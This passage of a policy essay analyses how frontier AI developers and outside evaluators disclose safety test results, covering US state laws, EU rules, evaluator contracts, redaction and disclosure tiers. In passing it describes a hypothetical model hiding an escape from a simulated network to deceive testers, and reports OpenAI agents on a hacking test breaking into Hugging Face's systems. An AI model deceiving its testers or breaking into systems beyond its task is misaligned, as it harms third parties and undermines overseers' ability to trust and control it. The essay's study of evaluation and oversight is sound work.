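| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Summary of risk assessments and results, by launch | Internal-use summaries, normally every three months; incident reports within 15 days | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | 1 January 2026 |
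| New York RAISE Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Summary of risk assessments and results, by launch | Internal-use summaries, normally every three months; incident reports within 72 hours | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Machine-readable summary, by launch; later, a redacted audit report | Internal-use summaries, normally every three months; incident reports within 72 hours; redacted audit report | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
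| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | No general right to evaluation results | Test documentation on request; serious incidents without undue delay | Not applicable, as results go to the AI Office in confidence | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Providers that sign it | Summary, where necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk | Safety framework; Model Report, normally by launch | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information | Published July 2025; signing is voluntary |

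The American minimum for disclosure may rise. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the office that runs it consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York could require more detail without passing a new law. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul is also considering extending the act, for example by adding emergency shutdown mechanisms.

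Congress could change all three state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill. According to the Politico reporting it cites, the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than it is. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

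### A dangerous result two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer with several billion dollars in revenue plans to launch a model in California in two weeks. Its staff test the model on a simulated company network, which the model takes over in every run without human help. They conclude that criminals could use the model to cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single attack.

The developer does not have to file anything straight away. The model has a dangerous capability, but nobody has been harmed, so there is no critical safety incident. That could change if the model deceived the developer during the test, for example by hiding an escape from the simulated network. The legal exception for tests designed to provoke deception would not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking.

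The developer must mention the finding in its next quarterly summary only if it bears on an assessment of risk from internal use. An assessment that considers only what customers might do with the model doesn't count. Even a required mention may not reach the state until weeks after launch. If the developer filed its last summary a week before the test, the next is due about 12 weeks after the test and 10 weeks after launch.

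By launch day, the developer must publish a summary of the cyber assessment and its result. The state acts don't entitle the authorities to an earlier copy, so California's officials may first learn about the capability from the company's website, when the public does. If the developer has signed the EU Code and is also launching in Europe, it should include the finding in its Model Report to the AI Office.

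The duty depends on what counts as a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Cyberattacks count only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. The model in this example qualifies because it works alone, but one that made human hackers much more effective might not, even if it were just as dangerous. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts even when a person is in charge.

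The developer can withhold the transcripts, commands, network design and elicitation techniques. If the model found a flaw in real software, the developer can also withhold the details of the flaw on public-safety grounds. It could not safely publish a report saying the model poses no catastrophic cyber risk, and a report that omits the subject might also be misleading.

A developer would struggle to show that redacting the headline score was necessary for public safety, because the score gives attackers little they can use, as argued in the previous section.

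A developer that needs more time can postpone the launch, which also postpones its duty to publish. These laws don't require a transparency report on a model that is never released, so a developer can keep an unreleased model's evaluation results to itself, except where it has to report on internal use.

A developer could also loosen its own safety framework. If it did so on the day of the test, it would have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the deadline would fall 16 days after launch. It would still have to publish the test result on time, but readers might not know until later that it had changed the threshold.

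The example would work almost the same way in New York or Illinois in 2027. Illinois would require the summary to be machine-readable, and both states would set a shorter deadline if an incident occurred.

### How legal duties compare with voluntary promises

Before these laws, whether a developer disclosed results depended mostly on its own policy. Many put this policy in a safety framework, a document that explains how the company looks for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

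*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers for each criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from developers not doing what a competitor already does.

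These totals measure risk management in general. Transparency is one of six topics under governance, which is one of four areas, so a low total doesn't prove that a company shares few results. The scores also reflect what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than that. The wording of the promises is better evidence about disclosure. The researchers found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions. As with the earlier promise to "aim to share" information, it is hard to show that a company has broken such a promise.

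The state laws improve on this by requiring developers to publish a summary of results by a deadline and to publicly justify material changes to their frameworks. The second requirement matters because the researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

What a developer must disclose also depends on its own framework. It has to summarise the assessments it carried out under that framework, so a developer that commits to little testing will have little to summarise. Large developers must also comply with their frameworks, and California can fine them up to $1 million per violation. This gives them a reason to write vague frameworks, since a precise commitment is easier to break. The laws limit this by requiring every framework to address certain subjects, including capability thresholds and the use of outside evaluators, but each company decides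 where to set its thresholds.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size, so bad publicity may well be a stronger deterrent. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just counts as large, and a far smaller share for the biggest ones.

### Should developers file results in confidence?

There is a good case for confidential filing. A report on how a model could escape its developer's controls may describe unfixed weaknesses, and publishing it could help someone exploit them. Developers may also be more candid if competitors can't read what they file. And a regulator that receives reports from several developers can notice a problem they share, which none of them could see alone.

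New York's act lets officials pass confidential incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange such reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

The main objection is that the public can't check developers' incident reports or internal-use assessments, because all three states exempt them from public-records laws. New York's exemption may have a gap, because it refers to internal-use assessments under section 1421, while the duty to file them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but someone who wanted the assessments could argue that it doesn't cover them.

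Each state will publish an annual report on incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These reports will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. So few companies train models this large that officials will have to leave out most of the interesting detail to keep the companies anonymous. Members of the public won't see the individual incident reports, and in New York and Illinois they can't sue over violations, so they depend on the attorney general to act.

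The regulator may not be able to check much itself, because it receives a summary written by the developer and the filing rules don't entitle it to the full assessment. The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear way yet to verify that a developer follows its own framework, and that Illinois is trying to address this with audits. However, confirming that a company ran every test it promised doesn't show that the tests were good.

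Employees and independent researchers may catch some errors in developers' disclosures. Illinois protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. New York has opened a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the state review safety frameworks. Its researchers could be especially useful if the state lets them compare confidential summaries with their own test results.

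The objection is a good reason to limit what developers can file in confidence, but not to publish everything. Details of an unfixed weakness should stay private. The existence of a filing is much less sensitive, and the state could publish a list of who filed a risk summary and when, so outsiders could spot missed deadlines. New York and Illinois will publish the names of large developers that have registered. The confidentiality rules apply only to the state's copy, so a developer can still publish its own once it has fixed the problem.

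## Agreeing with the developer what an evaluator may publish

The state laws give outside evaluators no right to publish, so what an evaluator can reveal depends on the contract it signs to get access. An evaluator that refuses the developer's terms can still test the public version after launch, but it loses the chance to test the model without safeguards or before people start using it.

Developers usually have more bargaining power in these negotiations, because they choose the evaluator and can choose a different one next time. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes an unequal relationship, in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on.

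When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and added that no other report on its website had needed such approval. An evaluator can write an honest report on these terms, but readers can't tell what it would have written without them.

The terms matter even more for embedded assessments, in which evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. These evaluators see far more than someone who tests a model from outside, but nearly all of it is confidential. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded assessments for the whole industry in September 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants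 the evaluators to check whether companies follow their stated safety practices, and to report incidents. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar commitment.

### What the contract should settle

Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. Technology companies ask most of their suppliers for similar terms. But if "confidential" means anything that isn't already public, it includes the evaluator's own scores, and the developer can veto the whole report. The contract should therefore state that scores and conclusions belong to the evaluator.

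The agreement should also settle what happens when confidentiality conflicts with the law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that an evaluator who receives a court order for documents should warn the developer, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. The paper also proposes preserving evaluators' whistleblowing rights and adding a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Without that promise, an evaluator may soften its conclusions to avoid a lawsuit.

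The next term is factual review, in which the developer reads a draft before publication and points out mistakes. This is worth having because an outsider can easily misunderstand a complicated internal system. The review needs a deadline, though, or the developer can postpone the report indefinitely by sending more comments. The contract should let the evaluator publish if the deadline passes without a reply.

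A redaction right lets the developer remove certain information from that draft. Under the limits Amodei proposed, a company could remove four kinds of material:

- security-sensitive information
- legally privileged information
- commercially sensitive information
- information that a third party gave it in confidence.

The developer could not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. That exception is essential because "commercially sensitive" is broader than the trade secrets that state laws let developers redact, and could cover almost any bad result that might hurt sales.

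Evaluators may also need to redact their own work. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, withholds hazardous information whether or not the developer objects. It decides what is hazardous by using a fixed reference set, consulting outside experts, or both. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but can't make it hide poor performance. SecureBio also states whether redactions materially affect its conclusions, which readers couldn't otherwise tell from the redacted text.

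Editorial control is the power to decide what a report concludes and how it is worded. A developer that has no right to redact a report can still weaken it by controlling the wording, for example by changing "failed" to "showed room for improvement". Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

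The companies dispute part of this account. OpenAI told Reuters that it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while they learn how its models work. Anthropic therefore has the most control over new firms, which have the least bargaining power. Those firms also have a reason to soften criticism in their first few reports if they want the restriction lifted.

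The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators, has set stricter conditions. As *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* summarises them, an evaluator should have the final say over its report, disclose and limit any conflict of interest, have no major business links with the developer, and receive pay that doesn't depend on its findings. The conditions appear in a public letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, that also calls for broad access and protection from retaliation. The group's earlier AEF-1 standard applies to outside assessments more generally, and SecureBio bases its redaction rules on it. The conditions and the standard are both voluntary, so an evaluator that insists on them may lose work to less strict competitors.

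An exit clause is the most drastic term, because it lets the developer block the findings altogether. Developers may be more willing to try an outside review if they know they can stop publication. But they will use the clause mostly when the findings are bad, so the published reports will make the industry look better than it is. A less damaging version still requires the parties to disclose the review's purpose and dates, so outsiders at least know that a report is missing.

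Finally, the evaluator needs permission to disclose the terms of the contract. The developer gives up very little by granting this, since a sentence such as "the company could remove any nonpublic information" contains no trade secrets. The contract should include this permission from the start, because a developer with embarrassing terms will be reluctant to grant it later.

### How much to publish

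*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out four levels of public reporting. At every level, the developer still receives the full findings in private.

| Level | What the public learns | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that a review took place | Least risk of leaks, legal trouble or bad publicity, so developers may agree to more reviews | No outside scrutiny, and no public pressure to fix problems |
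| Statement that a review occurred | The developer, the purpose and the dates | Prevents secret reviews at little extra risk | Readers may assume that a developer with a reviewer must have good practices |
| Summary report | Scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Less work and less sensitive detail than a full report, but enough for readers to judge how confident to be | Readers can't check the evidence, and the parties may disagree about what to include |
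| Detailed report | All of the above, plus methods, evidence, reasoning and open questions | Readers can find gaps and tell firm conclusions from tentative ones, and other developers can learn from it | More work, longer talks about redactions and a greater risk of exposing weaknesses |

A bare statement may be worse than its place in the table suggests, because it can mislead customers in a way that saying nothing doesn't. A company can mention an independent review in its advertising whatever the reviewer found, and the reviewer can't correct a false impression without breaking the contract.

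A summary report avoids that problem, but the developer and the evaluator may disagree about what counts as important. The paper's example is a near miss that exposed a serious weakness. The developer may want to leave it out because it caused no harm, while the evaluator may think it the most useful thing in the report.

The paper recommends publishing detailed reports at least quarterly, and letting developers make narrow redactions but not block publication. It argues that companies change their models and safeguards so often that findings soon go out of date. The developer should publish a response saying which recommendations it will adopt and when, and why it rejects the others. Readers could then see whether a problem in the spring report was still there in the autumn.

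This is a sensible aim, but nobody has tried it. When the paper came out, the only embedded assessments had been two short pilots, one with a single evaluator at Anthropic for three weeks and one at OpenAI for six days. Detailed reports are also harder to publish every quarter, because the more evidence a report contains, the longer the two sides may spend discussing redactions. A contract could handle this by requiring a summary on a fixed date and letting the disputed evidence follow once they agree on it.

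Quarterly reports make less sense for a one-off test of a new model, because readers most need the result at launch. But the same four levels apply, and so does the argument for including the evidence.

### What METR and Apollo agreed to

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies had no right to approve the report, but METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments.

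METR was free to state its conclusions, but it could not always show why it had reached them. It first wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what nonpublic information METR could use. The companies could redact or anonymise anything nonpublic about themselves. METR noted this explicitly only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting material was removed without a note.

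Participants could also leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their nonpublic information. The report names four companies, but readers cannot know whether any others took part and left.

METR was unusually frank about how these relationships affected its judgement. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Many careful authors would cut such claims anyway, but METR was judging their relevance while hoping to work with the companies again. Better contract terms would not remove this pressure, because it comes from depending on access that the companies grant voluntarily.

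OpenAI had broader redaction powers in the second case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI's offices by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI. The parties agreed at the outset that the report could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but that OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information.

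Readers can partly see how OpenAI used this power. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others, using curly brackets to distinguish the paraphrases from quotations. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

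Marking paraphrases with brackets is good practice under weak terms, because a paraphrase preserves most of what an agent was thinking and the brackets show readers that the words are not the agent's own. But OpenAI's feedback also led the investigators to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and those changes are not marked. METR stood by its substantive claims but acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators after a serious incident.

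The investigators' one source of leverage was that they could report what they had been unable to check. OpenAI had originally planned for them to spend two days on its premises. When they noted gaps in the data in their drafts, it invited them back twice and eventually gave them a more complete set of transcripts. A developer has a reason to let an evaluator check something if it expects the public report to say otherwise that the evaluator could not. The right to describe limitations is therefore worth defending even when an evaluator has to accept redactions.

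OpenAI's newer agreements have tighter limits on redaction. On 16 November it signed up four evaluators, including Apollo Research, which will have a team of six working inside the company for four months. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

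Under one unusual term, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents a report from relying on office gossip. But if an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues skipped a safety test, and no document shows it, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn what the claim was.

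thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. On publication alone, they are better for readers than the Hugging Face terms, because they rule out the worst reason for a redaction.

### Why developers want control, and how far that justifies it

Developers have three main reasons for wanting a say over publication.

Security is the best reason for a developer to limit what an evaluator publishes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that evaluators with deep access can learn how to get around a model's safeguards, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. This risk justifies removing working attack instructions, but most reports can describe a weakness without them.

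Developers also worry about trade secrets, with some reason. An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words can sometimes work out the model's size and design. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI fear that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. Controlling what the report says would not prevent this, because a person can take a secret to a competitor without publishing it. More direct measures include company-managed laptops, limits on taking copies offsite, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. The companies have also discussed having employees observe evaluators at work, and stopping evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second idea would make evaluators harder to find, because few people have the necessary skills.

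The trade-secret argument is harder to answer when an evaluator needs the secret to judge a model's risk. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such information can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property. For example, the way a company trains a model to behave may give it a commercial advantage but also be the reason to doubt that the good behaviour will last.

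Legal exposure is the third reason. Once a developer shares board minutes or an incident report with an outsider, a court may be able to order their disclosure. Editing the public report does little to reduce that risk, because it arises when the developer shares the document. Letting evaluators read such documents on the premises without keeping copies would help more. A published finding could also prompt a lawsuit or an investigation, which would harm the developer, but suppressing the finding would hide the problem from the people it may have harmed.

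Developers can also point out that these reviews are voluntary, and that harsh terms may mean fewer of them. This concern influenced METR's drafting. The argument was stronger when a company could refuse an outside review unnoticed. By the end of September 2026, six large technology companies had signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, though it doesn't specify how. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California has passed laws to set standards for organisations that verify AI systems and to create a registry of evaluators. The state's governor also asked experts to advise on whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies building the most powerful systems.

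Developers also need credible reports. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes third-party assessments as a way to build confidence in safety claims, but a report won't build much confidence if the developer had the power to rewrite it.

### Accepting one redaction and refusing another

Suppose an evaluator tests a model that is already on sale. Its draft report includes this passage: "A 60-word prompt made the model help with a simulated break-in in 14 of 20 attempts. The developer knew about this weakness before launch and has not fixed it." An appendix contains the prompt. The contract uses Amodei's limits, and the developer asks for two redactions.

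First, the developer wants to remove the prompt. The evaluator should agree, because anyone could paste the prompt into the model and get the same help. The evaluator can still describe the prompt as short and say whether writing it took any special skill, and should mention the redaction and state that it doesn't affect the conclusion. Once a fix stops the prompt from working, the evaluator can publish it, provided it doesn't work on other models.

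Second, the developer wants to remove the words "in 14 of 20 attempts" and the sentence about what it knew before launch. It calls them commercially sensitive because a large customer may cancel its contract. The evaluator should refuse. The developer may well lose the customer, but only because the customer would learn that the safeguard often fails. The figure would be of little use to an attacker. The developer can still challenge the facts during its review. If it shows, for example, that it discovered the weakness a week after launch, the evaluator should correct the report.

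In both cases, a redaction is justified only if the harm would come from somebody using the information, and not from somebody thinking less of the developer.

A third request could be harder. Suppose the report concludes that a simple fix won't work because of how the developer designed its safeguard, and the developer asks the evaluator to remove the design. The design is a trade secret, since a competitor could copy it, but readers can't check the evaluator's reasoning without it. The evaluator should remove the design, keep the conclusion and state that the redaction is material, so that readers know they are taking the conclusion on trust.

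## Sorting results by audience

Material that an evaluator cuts from a public report may still be useful to some people. The developer needs to see the prompt that got past its safeguards, and a government biosecurity team may need to know which stage of an attack the model could help with. Disclosure tiers let an evaluator share each item with selected audiences instead of publishing it or hiding it from everyone.

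### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) reflects the early thinking of the Forum's member AI companies. It sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers and recommends sharing an item more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard (which is the risk of drawing attackers' attention to an idea they might have missed).

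The public tier has 11 items. A report should give the research question, the scientific domain and the general method, such as an automated benchmark or a controlled trial. If people took part, it should describe their expertise and their experience with the model. It should name the models tested, show example tasks, explain how the evaluators calculated the scores, and state the limitations and main findings. The findings include accuracy, human performance for comparison, and an overall risk level with and without safeguards. If the evaluators used a public benchmark, they should publish the methods and results in full.

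The middle tier is for "trusted networks", which can include government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers and organisations that pass information between them. They can receive four more items:

- the full threat model, meaning who the attacker is, what they are trying to do and where AI would help
- the detailed test methods, including datasets too sensitive or valuable to publish
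- a detailed interpretation of the results
- the "model enhancements", which is the Forum's term for elicitation techniques.

Even inside the network, evaluators should keep most of a threat model private if the attack it describes would be catastrophic.

The private tier is for those who can act on the information, such as the developer, the evaluator and national security agencies. It covers specific weaknesses in a model, private datasets, and the training data that made the model better at a biology test. Details of a weakness can go to more people after a fix, or after a set period such as 12 months.

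### Items that move with the result

Eight of the 18 items carry an asterisk, which means their tier can depend on what the test finds. They are the models tested, task examples, analysis method and main findings in the public tier; everything except the detailed methods in the middle tier; and specific weaknesses in the private tier. Under the footnotes, evaluators may also hold back the exact field of biology or details about participants, which brings the number of items that can depend on the result to ten.

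Evaluators would normally publish the name of the model they tested, but the Frontier Model Forum says they shouldn't if the model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. It also says they should name any model already publicly available, partly so that outside experts can work on the problem. These two rules conflict when a publicly available model has such a weakness and it hasn't been fixed. An evaluator could resolve this by naming the model but not disclosing the weakness until the developer has fixed it.

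Experts disagreed about where to put elicitation details, which help readers interpret a score but could also help attackers. Many wanted them to be public. Without a consensus, the Forum put them in the middle tier but suggested that evaluators might publish how many hours they spent and general principles such as the use of tools.

Reporting only the hours spent isn't much help, since a skilled team may achieve more in 30 hours than a weak one in 300. McCaslin and colleagues want a public list of the methods in every report, and give full credit only to reports that also describe the prompts, the token limit and the sampling settings. They cite research in which single techniques, such as giving a model tools, raised benchmark scores as much as switching to a significantly larger model. If so, leaving the elicitation methods out of a report can mislead readers about as badly as leaving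 out which model the evaluators tested. Publishing the tools, budget and general approach would fix most of this problem, and the exact prompts could stay in the middle tier.

### Other ways to draw the lines

ISED, the federal department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, treats openness as the default in its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?* The guidance says evaluators should always report a test's purpose and methods, the model and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. It says they should withhold three things: hazardous datasets, techniques for getting past safeguards, and test questions that might leak into training data.

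Under the guidance, an evaluator who withholds a dataset should also explain how it was built and checked, and could add some synthetic examples. As in the Forum's scheme, the audiences are the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. But the withheld material is mostly about how the test works rather than its results, so the decision to withhold it depends less on those results.

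Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose rules for papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Authors would list every claim they make about a powerful model's safety and choose a tier for the evidence behind it:

| Tier | Who can check the evidence | What the authors can claim |
|---|---|---|
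| Public | Anyone, by rerunning the test | Whatever the evidence supports |
| Controlled | A confidential panel, which publishes a short statement on whether the evidence is adequate | A strong claim, with the panel's caveats |
| Claim-restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, not a reason to release a model |

In an invented example, a paper claims that safety training keeps a model below a danger threshold. A panel inspects all 2,400 test prompts and accepts the claim with three caveats. One is that the automated grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200 answers. The paper also mentions 90 days of monitoring with no escalation in incidents, but outsiders can't check this, so it counts only as context.

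This discourages people from asking for secrecy, which the Forum's tiers do not. Reviewers can also challenge the tier an author picks, and the panel can decide that the evidence is safe to publish. The drawback is that the restriction applies to warnings as well as reassurances, so a researcher whose evidence is too dangerous to show even to the panel couldn't use it to claim that a model had crossed a threshold. A looser rule for warnings would make sense, because a false alarm usually does less harm than false reassurance and gives others a reason to check.

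The panel would also be small. The proposed pilot would cover at most five papers per conference cycle, and each paper would take 40 to 60 hours of panel time.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, deals with sharing between governments. The British and American institutes are in countries with leading AI developers, so they often know things that other members of the international network of AI safety institutes don't. When information would be useful to share, Thurnherr suggests asking whether it could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked, and whether it contains sensitive or proprietary material.

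If both answers are no, the information is a "No Brainer", and the institutes should share it by default. This category includes evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident. If either answer is yes, the information is "High Trust", and the institutes should keep it from the network for now but could perhaps share it with a particular ally. Everything else is a "Gray Area", including detailed test methods and forecasts of what future models will do.

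The result of a pre-launch test moves from "High Trust" to the "Gray Area" once the model is on sale. Before launch, a leak could help the developer's competitors, and the developer might then stop cooperating with an institute that can't force it to cooperate. A leak after launch would do less damage. But waiting until launch means that other governments may learn about a dangerous capability only when people in their countries can already use it.

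### What outsiders need in a public report

A report can follow any of these schemes and still give readers too little information to judge the result. The STREAM checklist, by McCaslin and colleagues, is a good way to check for this. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The total measures only the reporting, so a report that fully describes a bad test can score well.

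Under some of the standard's most useful criteria, evaluators should report what score would be strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether they chose that score before the test. In one of the standard's examples, science undergraduates score 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The evaluators decide beforehand that a model scoring lower almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, and that a higher score would call for more testing. A developer that hadn't set a threshold in advance could describe a score of 65% as reassuring.

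Other criteria make it harder to hide weak evidence. Readers should learn how often graders agreed, whether the sample question was typical, how long the developer had to interpret the results before launch, and whether anyone disagreed about their meaning. This should all be in one document, so that an important caveat doesn't end up in a separate paper that few people read.

Reports should also give results with and without safeguards, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows with four models from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70% to 75% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry. When the researchers turned 39 of the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with only 10% to 15%. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so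 the multiple-choice score was a rough stand-in for what those versions could do. Still, reporting only one of these results would have hidden either the models' similar abilities or their different safeguards.

If publishing a score is too risky, Bowen and colleagues would have developers at least say whether the model crossed a threshold. The developer would give the full methods and results to a government institute, which would write a public summary. Readers would then rely on the institute's judgement, so the institute should say how much of the evidence it saw.

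The Forum keeps threat models in the middle tier, while STREAM calls for them in the public report. The two are compatible because STREAM doesn't require the full threat model. Its example describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and explains why laboratory troubleshooting would be an obstacle for them. This shows readers why the test matters without giving them a usable plan.

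### Placing one biology evaluation

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model on laboratory virology. It decides in advance that a model that matches specialists would cross a danger threshold. Twenty virologists average 40% on the evaluator's 200 private questions. With safeguards off, the model answers 114 correctly (57%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 64%). The evaluator also runs a public biology benchmark and finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's safeguards in 30 of 50 attempts.

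| Item | Audience | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research question: can the model solve laboratory problems as well as a virologist? | Public | Readers need to know what the score measures |
| Domain: virology, without naming the viruses | Public | The field reveals little, but a list of viruses could suggest targets |
| General method: 200 short-answer questions marked by experts | Public | Readers can judge how realistic the test is |
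| Methods and score for the public benchmark | Public | Anyone can already get the questions |
| Participants: 20 virologists with doctorates | Public | Shows how demanding the 40% baseline is |
| A sample question about a harmless virus, with an answer | Public | Shows the difficulty without helping an attacker |
| Scoring method, number of runs and confidence interval | Public | Readers can check whether the gap could be chance |
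| Main finding: 57% against 40%, above the threshold | Public | Warns people without telling them how to do anything |
| Limitations: written answers only, no laboratory work | Public | A good written answer doesn't prove that a novice could do the work |
| Elicitation effort: hours, tools and token budget | Public | Shows whether the score is likely to be too low |
| The model's name | Private until the developer fixes the safeguard or launches the model | Naming it earlier would draw attention to a model with a serious weakness |
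| Full threat model | Trusted network | Could serve as the outline of an attack |
| Marking guide and method for writing questions | Trusted network | Useful to other evaluators, but the guide contains hazardous answers |
| Scores for each laboratory technique | Trusted network | Shows where the model would help an attacker most |
| Elicitation prompts and fine-tuning method | Trusted network | Would work on similar models |
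| The phrasing that beats the safeguards | Private | The developer can fix it, and anyone else could use it |
| Fine-tuning data | Private | Could make another model more dangerous |
| The 200 questions and answers | Private | Hazardous, and a leak would spoil the test |

The model's name is the hardest detail to assign to an audience. Without it, the public learns that some model is better than specialists at this test, but buyers can't tell which one. The UK institute once published anonymous results for four leading models, so withholding the name is feasible, but it is a poor choice once people can use the model. California also requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by launch, so there would be little point in withholding the name after that.

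Deciding who should see the scores for each technique is harder than it looks. Biosecurity officials could use the scores to decide which laboratory supplies or services to watch, so the evaluator should make sure these officials are in the network.

### What a missing item gives away

Now suppose the model had scored 25%. The scores for each technique would be much less dangerous, since they would mostly show what the model couldn't do, and the evaluator might well publish them. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more openness in this situation, because outsiders need evidence to check a claim that a model lacks a capability. But if a model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum's guidance lets researchers keep most of the potentially harmful information private.

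A reader who knows both rules can guess that a report without the detailed scores is about a dangerous model, even though each rule is sensible on its own.

Economists explained this in 1981. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in boxes that hold up to 100. Buyers can't look inside, but they know the seller knows the number of apples. The seller can't lie but can be vague. If the seller labels a box "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and states the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, also concluded that buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be bad news.

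The same thing can happen with evaluation results. Say that a model's danger is equally likely to be low, medium, high or critical, scored from 1 to 4, and that developers want to look safe:

1. If every developer stays silent, readers assume the average, 2.5. A developer with a score of 1 looks safer by publishing.
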